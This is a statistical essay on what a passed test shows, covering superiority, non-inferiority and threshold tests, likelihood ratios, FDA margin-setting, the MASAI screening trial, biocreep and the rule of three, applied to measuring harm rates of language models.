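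Lykken gives an example of a theory whose prediction was confirmed without making the theory more believable to his colleagues. Sapolsky proposed that some psychiatric patients unconsciously believe that conception happens through the mouth and birth through the anus. He predicted that these patients would tend to see frogs in inkblots and to have eating disorders. Of 31 patients who saw frogs, 19 had eating disorders, compared with 5 of 31 who did not, a highly significant difference. Lykken asked 20 colleagues, most of them clinicians, how probable they thought the theory was. Their median answer was 1% both before and after they heard the results. They found it easy to believe that seeing frogs went with eating disorders, but could think of several likelier reasons, for instance that both were signs of immaturity.

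### Reporting the size of the improvement

More data makes confidence intervals narrower in both physics and psychology, a point that one of the first replies to Gelman raised as a question. The weakness Meehl identified appears when someone reduces the result to "passed" and discards the estimate.

Suppose that on 200,000 prompts per model the developer observes a cut of exactly 2.0 points, as the method predicted. If the prediction is right, the estimate should usually lie within about 0.14 points of 2.0, because the standard error is only 0.069. If the method does nothing, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.406 points around zero, so 2.0 is 4.93 standard deviations away. The likelihood ratio compares the heights of the two normal curves at the observed value:

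likelihood ratio = (0.406 / 0.069) × exp(4.93² / 2) ≈ 1.1 million

The pass alone had a ratio of 2.6. If the observed cut had been 0.3 points, the candidate would also have passed, but the estimate would have been overwhelming evidence against a 2-point effect. A reader who learns only that the candidate passed can't tell these results apart. In a huge sample, a barely significant pass can even favour the null hypothesis. This is called Lindley's paradox.

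The physicists' approach would be to test the predicted 2-point cut itself and count the method as successful if the estimate is within 1.96 standard errors of the prediction. The table compares this with the superiority test.

| Prompts per model | Likelihood ratio of a pass on the superiority test | Likelihood ratio if the estimate agrees with the predicted 2-point cut | Likelihood ratio of an observed cut of exactly 2.0 points |
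|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 12 | 4.6 | 27 |
| 20,000 | 4.6 | about 3,400 | about 32,000 |
| 200,000 | 2.6 | about 450,000 | about 1.1 million |

With 2,000 prompts, agreement with the prediction is weak evidence, because any result from 0.65 to 3.35 points agrees with it, and incidental shifts plus sampling error often produce results in that range. With 200,000 prompts, only results between about 1.86 and 2.14 points agree.

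The million-to-one figure depends heavily on the assumption that incidental shifts follow a normal distribution, in which a shift of five standard deviations is extremely rare. Checking that assumption would take a great many training runs. If the shifts had the same standard deviation but followed a distribution with more extreme values (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the ratio would be about 2,400. A vaguer prediction would lower the ratio less. If the developer had predicted only a cut between 0 and 4 points, with every value equally likely, an observed cut of 2.0 would still be nearly 50,000 times as probable under that prediction as under normally distributed shifts. In all these cases the estimate is much stronger evidence than the pass alone.

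*Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, a meta-analysis of research on video games and aggression, takes a similar view of large samples in general. It supports using them to make estimates more precise but warns against using them merely to reach significance.

However, a bigger improvement is not always better evidence for the method. Lykken calculated that Sapolsky's theory should have predicted 33%, using generous guesses about how many patients who saw frogs held the unconscious belief and how many of those would have eating disorders. The observed 61% was significantly higher, which suggested that something other than the theory was responsible. Similarly, if a method that should cut harm by 2 points appears to cut it by 4, the developer should look for another cause, such as a model that has started refusing harmless requests too.

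### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to collect less data when testing a theory. Wilson, Harris and Wixted (2022), in *Theoretical false positive psychology*, argue that countless nuisance factors can produce small effects of no theoretical interest, so the true effect may never be exactly zero. As David Morgan explains in the Psychonomic Society's *The Goldilocks zone of sample size*, they recommend the largest possible sample for measuring an effect. For testing a theory, they recommend choosing a sample size that takes into account how likely the theory is to be true, because a very large sample will also detect irrelevant effects in the predicted direction.

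The running example has such an optimum, at just under 2,000 prompts. But a smaller sample helps only because it raises the improvement needed to pass, and the developer can raise that directly. A candidate tested on 2,000 prompts passes if it scores at least 1.13 points better, and the likelihood ratio of the pass is 12. If the developer keeps the 1.13-point requirement and tests on 200,000 prompts, the ratio rises to about 380. Limiting the sample makes sense when people will see only the word "significant" and nobody can change the pass rule, but otherwise it throws away information.

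Serlin and Lapsley propose a "good-enough principle", which requires researchers to say in advance how large an effect must be, or how close to a predicted value, to count as support. A trivial effect then fails, however large the sample. In their example, a theory predicts an average of 10, and a researcher will accept a true average within half a standard deviation of that. With 32 observations averaging 9.8, the researcher can reject the hypothesis that the true average lies outside this range.

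For the safety method, the developer might require a cut of at least 1 point, so that passing means rejecting any smaller cut. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then about 110 on 2,000 prompts, 700 on 20,000 and 330 on 200,000. It still declines in very large samples, because incidental shifts will occasionally exceed 1 point, but it approaches about 160 instead of 2. The requirement also reduces power in small tests. On 2,000 prompts, a method that works exactly as claimed passes only 42% of the time.

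Serlin and Lapsley think physics needs the same band. They argue that no theory is exactly true, so physicists who could measure with unlimited precision would reject every prediction they made. The reader of Gelman's post who defended directional predictions pointed out that physicists' predictions are often ranges, because they depend on constants that have to be measured. If so, a test is stronger when its prediction rules out more of the plausible results, and a developer can make a stronger prediction than "the harm rate will fall" without a theory of language models like those in physics.

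Lykken preferred to test several predictions from the same theory, which he called multiple corroboration. If a false theory has a 1/2 chance of getting each of n independent predictions right, it has only a (1/2)ⁿ chance of getting them all right. If a true theory were certain to get them all right, five successes would give a likelihood ratio of 32 in its favor, compared with 2 for a single success.

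The difficulty is that the results may not be independent, as Lykken acknowledged in a footnote. A developer might report that harmful answers became less frequent in five categories, from weapons to self-harm. But if the candidate has become more cautious about everything, one incidental change has produced all five results, and together they are hardly better evidence than one alone. The developer would do better to add predictions that would fail if the candidate had only become more cautious, such as that refusals of harmless requests will not rise, or that the improvement will disappear when the part of the training data specific to the method is removed.

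Lykken applied his standard to his own work. In 1957 he had found that a group of prisoners diagnosed as psychopaths were slower than other people to learn to fear an electric shock. In 1968 he offered odds of only 2 to 1 that the finding held for such psychopaths in general, and 3 to 2 that another investigator using different methods would confirm it. By then, researchers had confirmed at least five predictions from his theory that psychopaths have a weak capacity for fear, and replicated three of them. He thought the theory deserved serious consideration but was rash to regard as proven, because at least one rival explanation fitted the findings equally well.

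Gelman would abandon the test of "no difference". He doesn't think social scientists should try to imitate physics, because any precise theory of human behaviour is a gross simplification that nobody expects to fit. He recommends building the best possible model of the data, finding out where it fails, and improving it as more data arrive. One reader remarked that this sounded more like engineering than statistics, which is hardly a drawback for a developer. With 200,000 prompts, a developer could estimate how much the method reduces harm for each kind of request, whether more training with it reduces harm further, and where it makes things worse.

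## Passing a non-inferiority test: what the margin allows

A developer who wants to replace one model with another doesn't always need to show an improvement. The candidate may be cheaper to run or better at other tasks, so it only has to be not much more harmful than the reference. To pass a non-inferiority test, the developer must reject the hypothesis that the candidate is worse by the margin m or more. Incidental shifts matter much less here than in superiority tests. A shift of a few tenths of a point can easily make an ineffective method look like an improvement, but it will rarely decide whether a candidate is 2 points worse. How much a pass shows depends mainly on the margin, because a candidate can be truly worse by any amount less than m and still correctly pass.

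### How often a candidate passes

The upper end of the 90% interval for d, which must lie below m, is 1.645 standard errors above the observed difference. The observed difference must therefore be smaller than m − 1.645 × SE. Observed differences scatter around the true difference d with a standard deviation of SE, which gives:

P(pass) = Φ((m − d)/SE − 1.645)

With 2,000 prompts per model, the standard error is 0.69 points. If the candidate is exactly as harmful as the reference, the 2-point margin equals 2.90 standard errors, and the candidate passes with probability Φ(1.26), or 90%. The table gives the chance of passing with this margin.

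| Prompts per model | Observed difference needed to pass | If no worse | If 1 point worse | If 1.8 points worse | If 2 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | at least 0.27 points better | 42% | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| 2,000 | less than 0.87 points worse | 90% | 42% | 9% | 5% |
| 10,000 | less than 1.49 points worse | almost 100% | 95% | 16% | 5% |
| 50,000 | less than 1.77 points worse | almost 100% | almost 100% | 42% | 5% |

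(The standard error again assumes a 5% harm rate for both models. Calculating it from the candidate's own higher rate makes a small difference: the 42% for a candidate 1 point worse on 2,000 prompts becomes 40%.)

To pass on 500 prompts, the candidate has to give fewer harmful answers than the reference. If the reference gives 25, the candidate can give at most 23. A test this small therefore rejects most candidates that are just as good as the reference, whereas under the rule of "no significant worsening" such candidates pass 95% of the time at any sample size. A developer who wants to pass a non-inferiority test has a reason to collect more data.

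An equivalence test adds a second requirement, that the candidate is not better by the margin or more. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, and the candidate passes if the whole 90% interval lies between −m and m. Its chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Φ((m − d)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((m + d)/SE − 1.645) − 1

or zero if this is negative. On 500 prompts it is negative for every d. The interval is about 4.5 points wide and has to fit into a space of 4 points, so no result can pass. On 2,000 prompts an equal candidate passes 79% of the time, compared with 90% on the non-inferiority test.

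The second requirement is usually unwanted for harm rates, since it would fail a candidate for being much safer. It makes sense when a change in either direction would be a warning sign. For example, if a developer has changed only the format in which a model's numbers are stored, a 3-point fall in harmful answers probably means that something else has changed too.

### What a larger sample adds

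The next table gives the likelihood ratio of a pass on the non-inferiority test, comparing "no worse" with four possible worsenings.

| Prompts per model | Against 1 point worse | Against 1.8 points worse | Against 2 points worse | Against 3 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 48 |
| 2,000 | 2.1 | 10 | 18 | about 900 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 20 | very large |
| 50,000 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 20 | very large |

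With more prompts, a pass is stronger evidence that the candidate is not worse by the margin or more. A candidate exactly 2 points worse passes 5% of the time at every sample size, so the ratio against it levels off at 20. A candidate 3 points worse passes less often as prompts are added, so the ratio against it grows without limit.

Adding prompts eventually makes a pass less useful for distinguishing between differences within the margin. Someone who starts at even odds between "no worse" and "1 point worse" should be about 70% confident in "no worse" after a pass on 500 prompts. After a pass on 50,000, they should still be at even odds, because a test that large passes the model almost every time in either case.

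A good test should pass a model that is 1 point worse, because the developer declared that much worsening acceptable. "Non-inferior" therefore doesn't mean "no worse". Readers who have the interval can avoid confusing the two, because on 50,000 prompts it extends only 0.23 points to either side of the estimate, which easily separates a 1-point worsening from none.

The sample a developer needs depends on how close the candidate is to the margin. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 1,470 prompts per model if the candidate is exactly as good as the reference, about 5,900 if it is 1 point worse, and about 147,000 if it is 1.8 points worse. A developer who assumes the two models are equally good will therefore choose too small a sample for an 80% chance of passing if the candidate is slightly worse.

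### Significantly worse and non-inferior

Suppose the reference gives 500 harmful answers and the candidate gives 600, each on 10,000 prompts. The observed difference is 1 point and the 90% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5, so the candidate is both significantly worse and non-inferior, like the drug that Schumi and Wittes describe. On the assumptions of the tables, a candidate that is truly 1 point worse will be found both significantly worse and non-inferior 89% of the time with a sample this large. The developer should report both that the new model is worse, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and that this is less than the 2 points declared acceptable.

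With fewer than about 2,570 prompts per model, a model cannot pass the test and also show a significant worsening, and some results support neither conclusion. For example, an observed worsening of 1 point on 2,000 prompts is too small to be significant and too large to pass.

### How drug regulators justify a margin

Companies usually run non-inferiority drug trials because an effective treatment already exists and giving seriously ill patients a placebo would be unethical. They still need to show that the new drug works, so the margin has to allow an indirect comparison with a placebo, which nobody in the trial received. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), derives the margin in two steps.

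The first step in setting the margin is to estimate, from earlier trials, how much better the established drug is than a placebo. A cautious estimate, usually the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, is called M1. A new drug that falls short of the established one by M1 might be no better than a placebo, so the margin cannot be larger than M1, even if doctors would regard a larger loss as unimportant. The second step is to decide how much of the established drug's benefit it would be acceptable to lose. This smaller figure, M2, is a clinical judgement and normally becomes the margin.

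The FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Pooled trials of the established drug, streptokinase, showed that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. M1 was set at the lower end of the interval, 2.1 points. The FDA decided that a new drug had to preserve at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of that size, and the FDA approved the drug.

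All this assumes that streptokinase still works as well as it did in the earlier trials, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. If other treatments have improved since then, streptokinase may now add less, and a margin of 1.05 points could exceed its entire remaining benefit. The FDA also wants reason to believe that the trial could have distinguished an effective drug from an ineffective one, a property called assay sensitivity.

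EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to the second step in its comments on an earlier draft of the guidance. It argued that a drug tested against a placebo only has to do better than the placebo, so ruling out a loss of M1 should be enough here too, without a subjective decision about how much benefit to preserve. The FDA kept the step, reasoning that these trials have no placebo group because the established treatment is too valuable to withhold, and that a new drug shouldn't be allowed to lose most of that value for the same reason. The FDA has the better argument, at least where the outcome is death or serious injury. Deciding how much loss is acceptable is subjective, but so is using M1 as the margin, since that means accepting the loss of nearly all the benefit.

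The opposite objection is that regulators accept margins that are too wide. For large trials in heart disease, the FDA acknowledges that requiring a new drug to keep more than half of the existing drug's benefit might be clinically reasonable but would usually make the trial too big to run. *The Non-Inferiority Margin*, a chapter on trial design, argues that feasibility should not determine the margin. With a margin of 20 percentage points, a treatment that is truly 15 points worse can pass, and this harms future patients who never agreed to take part in the trial. If the justified margin makes the trial infeasible, the chapter recommends reconsidering the design rather than widening the margin.

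Halving the margin quadruples the required sample size, which in a heart-attack trial may mean recruiting tens of thousands more patients. In a model test, cutting the margin from 2 points to 1 raises the number of prompts needed per model from about 1,470 to 5,900. Good prompts and reliable scoring cost money, but developers can seldom argue as convincingly as a drug company that a larger test is infeasible.

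### What would justify 2 points?

The FDA's guidance covers effectiveness and expressly excludes using such trials to evaluate safety, so its rules don't transfer directly to harm rates. But the first step has a natural counterpart, in which M1 would be the benefit of the reference model's safety training. A developer can measure that benefit by giving the same prompts to a version of the model without that training.

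Suppose this version answers 30% of the prompts harmfully, against 5% for the reference. The safety training then prevents harmful answers to 25% of prompts. Preserving half of that benefit, as in the reteplase trial, would allow a margin of 12.5 points and a candidate that answers 17.5% of prompts harmfully. Hardly anyone would accept this as "not materially worse". The 2-point margin preserves 92% of the benefit but still allows harmful answers to rise from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase. The limit set in the first step will therefore often be far too generous, and the choice of margin depends almost entirely on the judgement made in the second.

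That judgement is easier to make about consequences than about percentages. If a model receives a million requests a day like those in the test, and its rate of harmful answers rises by 2 percentage points, it will give 20,000 more harmful answers a day. Whether this is tolerable depends on whether the answers contain insults or instructions for making a weapon, and on what users gain from the new model. The FDA likewise allows a wider margin when a drug has fewer side effects, and expects a narrower one when failure is irreversible. *The Non-Inferiority Margin* recommends giving reasons that a doctor or patient could evaluate, and criticizes teams' tendency to leave the choice of margin to the statistician. A statistician can estimate the benefit of the old treatment, but has no special authority on how much of it other people should give up.

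A margin in percentage points also allows a larger relative increase in harm when the prompts are easy. If the reference has a harm rate of only 1%, a 2-point margin allows the rate to triple. A candidate with the same harm rate as the reference is also more likely to pass, 94% of the time instead of 42%, because the standard error on 500 prompts falls from 1.4 points to 0.6. A developer can prevent this by stating the margin as a ratio, for example no more than 1.4 times the reference's harm rate. A low harm rate then makes the test harder to pass, because there are fewer harmful answers to compare.

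### Margins chosen for convenience or after the results

Suppose a developer has 500 prompts and wants an equal candidate to pass 90% of the time. Solving the formula for m gives a margin of 4 points. A candidate that is 2 points worse will then pass 43% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass, comparing "no worse" with "2 points worse", is only 2.1, down from 8.5 with the 2-point margin. The wider margin gives an equal candidate a better chance of passing, but it makes a pass much weaker evidence against a 2-point worsening.

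Choosing the margin after seeing the results is worse. Any finite result passes if the margin is wide enough, so a developer who is free to pick any margin is certain to pass, and the pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. Even a developer who only plans to try 2 points, then 3, then 5 until the candidate passes is in effect using a 5-point margin. On 500 prompts, an equal candidate then passes 98% of the time and one that is 2 points worse passes 70% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1.4. When a trial fails to show superiority, the FDA does not accept a finding of non-inferiority if the company chose the margin after the results were known.

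The confidence interval is still valid if the developer chooses the margin after seeing the results. If its upper end is 3.1 points, the data are evidence against a worsening of more than 3.1 points, whatever the margin. But the developer can't claim that 3.1 points is acceptable under a standard set before anyone knew what margin the candidate needed to pass. A developer who forgot to declare a margin can still publish the interval without calling the candidate "non-inferior".

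Software teams often choose poor margins because they set them before they know how much a measurement normally varies, according to Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?*. These margins tend to be so loose that everything passes, or so tight that they block most changes and people want to remove the check. Spotify therefore advises teams to start by looking only for significant worsening, and to adopt non-inferiority tests after about a dozen experiments. That may be sensible for page-loading times, but a developer testing for harmful answers could instead learn about the variation from models it has already released, and have a margin ready for the next one.

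### A narrow pass in breast-cancer screening

The MASAI trial, one of the largest non-inferiority trials of an AI system, shows how demanding such a test can be. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and marked suspicious findings. Because this could miss more cancers, the main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

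Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, set a margin of 20%, so the interval cancer rate with AI support could be at most 1.20 times the standard rate. They report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the upper end of that interval, 1.18, is below 1.20.

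The trial passed narrowly. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 without, which works out to 82 and 93 interval cancers. The standard calculation for a ratio of two rates reproduces the published confidence interval from these counts. If the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been 1.21 and the trial would have failed.

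More than 100,000 women took part, but the precision of the result depends on the 175 who developed interval cancers. If the two methods were equally good and interval cancers were this rare, a trial of this size would pass less than a quarter of the time. As in the running example with 500 prompts, the new method could pass only if its observed result was better than the old one's.

The researchers fixed the margin in advance, so the pass is valid, and there are reasons to accept a small risk. AI-supported screening found a larger share of the cancers than standard screening (80.5% against 73.8%), with the same rate of correct negative results, and it reduced the radiologists' workload. An increase of 20% over the standard rate of interval cancers would mean about one extra case for every 2,800 women screened, and a woman can use that figure to judge the margin for herself.

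The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It observed 12% fewer, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, and the P value for the difference was 0.41. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported that AI reduces the rate of cancer diagnosis in the years after screening by 12%. Treating a non-inferiority pass as proof of superiority is as unjustified as the reverse error, in which a developer treats a failed superiority test as proof of non-inferiority.

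### Equivalence claims without a margin

Developers often compress a language model, for instance by storing its numbers with less precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They then announce that the loss in quality is "negligible". Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 17 such claims from research papers, model cards and software vendors' documentation, 16 of which were eligible for an audit. None of the 16 came with a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "matches", and the other six cited a measured number rather than a limit that the result had to meet.

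Singh therefore supplied a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy and calculated how many test questions each of the 16 claims would need. Five claims were reported in too little detail to assess. Of the other 11, ten had used enough questions. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced a compression method called GPTQ, had used 1,838 questions when it needed 2,010, though 1,838 would be enough under a slightly different assumption about how often the models disagree. Most of the evaluations Singh could assess were therefore large enough, but they did not state how much loss would have been too much, and adding questions cannot make up for that omission.

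A reported result is easy to mistake for a margin. Singh at one stage treated each source's largest reported loss as the margin its authors had chosen, which raised the number of undersized evaluations from one to five. He later reduced the count to four, and that figure was public for ten days before he withdrew it. He then restored the uniform margin of 2 points, which returned the count to one.

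One vendor said it set no threshold because "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact". A hospital and a game studio may well need different margins, which is a reason to publish enough data for users to apply their own. None of the 16 sources released question-by-question results for the tasks on which its claim was based.

Singh also analysed 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. Among older models compressed by volunteers, 4.9% of comparisons established equivalence within 2 points and 26.5% showed a significant difference. Among newer models from one vendor, 17.2% established equivalence and 6.1% showed a significant difference. Most comparisons in both groups showed neither because they used too few questions. His totals also imply that 11 comparisons showed both equivalence and a significant difference, so the result in the 10,000-prompt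 example also occurs in practice.

Even a convincing pass shows only that the net difference is within the margin. In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Similarly, a candidate could match the reference's 5% harm rate while giving fewer rude answers and more dangerous ones. A developer who cares about the distinction needs a separate margin for each kind of harm.

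### How shared questions reduce the sample

The audit's question counts come from this formula:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / m)²

Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% significance level, 0.842 to 80% power, and s is the standard deviation of the difference on a single question. If each model answers its own set of questions and both have accuracy p, s² is 2p(1 − p). If both answer the same questions and are equally accurate, s² is the share of questions that only one of them gets right, as in the test by Kübler and colleagues.

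Compressed models usually agree with their originals, so compression changes the outcome on only a small share of questions. The median share in Singh's data was 12%, for which the formula requires 1,855 shared questions. Testing the models on separate sets would require 7,722 questions for each model. The reduction varies by benchmark. Sharing questions lowers the requirement from 7,617 to 519 on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, but only from 2,671 to 1,184 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to how many shared questions it requires. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, requires 749, while the easier MMLU requires 2,164 because compression changes the outcome on more of its questions.

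In the running example, two unrelated models with harm rates of 5% would differ on 9.5% of prompts by chance. If the reference and the candidate differ on only 3%, the number of prompts needed for 80% power falls from about 1,470 per model to about 460 given to both. Pairing is the easiest way to make a non-inferiority test more precise, as long as the same prompts are a fair test of both models.

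Singh's counts give 60% power for equivalence when the compressed model is exactly as accurate as the original, not the 80% he describes. His appendix correctly explains 1.645 as the value for running each of the two one-sided tests at the 5% level. But 0.842 gives such a model an 80% chance of passing each test separately. The model fails the test against being too much worse 20% of the time and the test against being too much better another 20% of the time. It can't fail both at once at these sample sizes, so it passes both 60% of the time.

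For 80% power on both sides, 1.282 must replace 0.842, which raises every count by about 39%, so the median case needs about 2,570 questions instead of 1,855. Singh's counts are correct for the one-sided claim that the compressed model is not worse by 2 points or more, which is probably what most users want to know. The correction wouldn't change the result of the audit, because the ten adequate evaluations were precise enough to detect differences of 0.9 points or less.

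### Biocreep: small losses that add up

A margin limits the loss in one comparison. If developers test each new release of a model only against the one before it, the permitted losses can accumulate. Drug researchers call this biocreep.

Suppose a developer makes five releases, each with a true harm rate 1 percentage point higher than the last, so the rate rises from 5% to 10%. The developer runs a non-inferiority test on each release, with a 2-point margin and 10,000 new prompts per model.

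| Release | Harm rate | Chance of passing against the previous release | Chance of passing against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | 7% | 89% | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 85% | almost none |
| 4 | 9% | 81% | almost none |
| 5 | 10% | 78% | almost none |

All five releases pass about 44% of the time. If every release had the 95% chance of passing given in the first table, the figure would be about 75% (0.945⁵ = 0.75), but the standard error grows as harmful answers become more common. On 50,000 prompts all five pass almost every time, while on 2,000 they do so about once in 250 attempts. Each pass is correct, since each release is within 2 points of its predecessor. Larger samples therefore make it more likely that the harm rate doubles over the five releases without any of them failing the test.

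In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for software that diagnoses disease. A manufacturer could update its program if the new version was non-inferior, with a 5-point margin, at both detecting the disease and clearing healthy patients, and superior at one or both. In one simulation, each update made the program 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update seemed a reasonable trade, but every two updates left the program 1.25 points worse on both measures. When the approval policy compared updates only with the latest version, the program deteriorated consistently.

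Comparing every release with the original limits the decline to about 2 points in the running example, but allows a larger decline if the models improve first. If a developer has reduced the harm rate from 5% to 2%, a next release at 6% would triple the harm rate and still have a 93% chance of passing against the original. Feng and colleagues tested this policy on a manufacturer whose updates improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The policy performed about as badly as approving every update.

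The policies that worked in their simulations required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. They tested each update against the oldest version first and stopped at the first failure. Because an update must pass every comparison, each comparison can use the full significance level without a correction for multiple testing. The policies also limited the expected number of bad approvals over a period, since someone who submits enough updates will eventually get a bad one through by luck. These policies controlled the decline and approved nearly as many good updates.

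Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated successive drug trials and found that biocreep was rare unless the constancy assumption failed. The five releases above decline because the example assumes that the developer makes each one worse than the last. If new models were better as often as they were worse, the test would block more of the worse ones than of the better ones, and the harm rate would fall on average.

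Whether a developer's updates resemble the five releases depends on why it makes them. Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may repeatedly simplify its software to make it cheaper, without intending to make it worse. A language-model developer under steady pressure to cut costs or refuse fewer requests would also push each update in the same direction. Keeping old models available for comparison costs relatively little, and all of them can be tested on the same prompts.

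But the comparisons have to use current prompts. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for preventing biocreep guarantee their error rates only if the data come from the same population throughout. Requests to a language model change, partly because users learn what the previous version would refuse. A release that was within 2 points of all its predecessors on last year's prompts may not be on this year's.

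## Passing an absolute threshold: harm rates, zero failures and capability limits

When developers compare each release only with the one before, the standard can drop a little each time. An absolute limit stays fixed because it doesn't depend on any earlier model. If the limit is a 1% harm rate, a model at 2% exceeds it even if its predecessor was at 3%. Developers need such limits mostly for serious harms, so 1% is more realistic here than the running example's 5%.

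### Three ways to be "below the limit"

"Below 1%" can refer to three pass rules. Under the observed-rate rule, a model passes if it answered less than 1% of the test prompts harmfully. Under the upper-bound rule, it passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for its harm rate is below 1%. Under the zero-failure rule, it passes only if it gave no harmful answers.

Under the upper-bound rule, the developer calculates the chance that a model exactly at the limit would give as few harmful answers as the candidate did, and passes the candidate if that chance is at most 5%. The rule allows no harmful answers on 299 prompts, one on 473, and up to 83 on 10,000.

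| Pass rule | Prompts | Harmful answers allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.9% | At exactly 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate below 1% | 299 | 2 | almost 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Observed rate below 1% | 10,000 | 99 | almost 100% | 84% | 49% |
| Observed rate below 1% | 100,000 | 999 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% |
| Upper bound below 1% | 299 | 0 | 74% | 7% | 5% |
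| Upper bound below 1% | 10,000 | 83 | almost 100% | 25% | 5% |
| Upper bound below 1% | 100,000 | 948 | almost 100% | 95% | 5% |
| No harmful answers | 299 | 0 | 74% | 7% | 5% |
| No harmful answers | 10,000 | 0 | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| No harmful answers | 100,000 | 0 | almost none | almost none | almost none |

Under the observed-rate rule, a model exactly at the limit passes about half the time, however many prompts the developer uses. A perfectly harmless model always passes, so it is only about twice as likely to pass as one at the limit. Using more prompts makes models that are clearly over the limit less likely to pass. A model with a 1.5% harm rate passes 17% of the time on 299 prompts and almost never on 10,000.

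The upper-bound rule keeps the chance of a wrong pass at or below 5%, so a larger sample mainly helps models whose true harm rate is below the limit. Models just under the limit need very large samples. For example, a model with a true rate of 0.9% needs about 59,000 prompts for an 80% chance of passing.

The zero-failure rule gets stricter as the test grows, because a model with harm rate p passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, passes 74% of the time on 299 prompts but only about once in 22,000 tests of 10,000 prompts. A developer who needs zero failures therefore has a reason to use as few prompts as possible, just as under the "no significant worsening" rule. On 100 prompts, even a model exactly at the limit passes 37% of the time. Requiring zero failures can be reasonable when a single failure, such as giving usable instructions for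 a weapon, would be unacceptable, but passing shows little unless the rule also sets a minimum number of prompts.

### The rule of three

A clean sheet doesn't show that the harm rate is zero. To find the upper bound, we look for the harm rate at which a clean sheet would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*, a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%.

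The same equation gives the length of clean sheet that a limit requires.

| Limit on the harm rate | Prompts needed, with no harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a model receives a million requests a day like those in the test, finding no harmful answers on 520 test prompts is compatible with as many as about 5,700 harmful answers a day. Lowering that bound to 100 a day requires finding none on nearly 30,000 prompts.

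These figures assume independent prompts, but test-writers often produce many from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. (Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly in a published result.)

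### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

A developer might also want to know whether a safety method has halved the harm rate. Kaur calculates how much a test of 520 prompts can contribute, measuring the evidence in bits. Converted into likelihood ratios, the results are:

| Rates compared | After no harmful answers | After one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
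| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

Finding no harmful answers is good evidence when the harm is common, because a model with a 1% harm rate would be expected to give about five. If the harm is rare, both models would probably give none, so the result hardly distinguishes them.

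According to Kaur, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than zero harmful answers if the higher of the two rates is below 0.133%, and weaker evidence if it is above. Kaur uses the second finding to answer people who dismiss benchmarks, but it is less surprising than it sounds. If the higher rate is 1%, a single harmful answer is fewer than expected, so it also favours the lower rate. One harmful answer favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%.

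If one of two very small harm rates is double the other, a single failure favours the higher rate by at most 2 to 1, because doubling the rate only doubles the chance of seeing one failure. This ratio applies to how often the model causes harm. If the question is whether the model can do something at all, such as produce working instructions for a nerve agent, one failure that testers can reproduce nearly settles it, whereas a test with no failures is almost no evidence that it can't.

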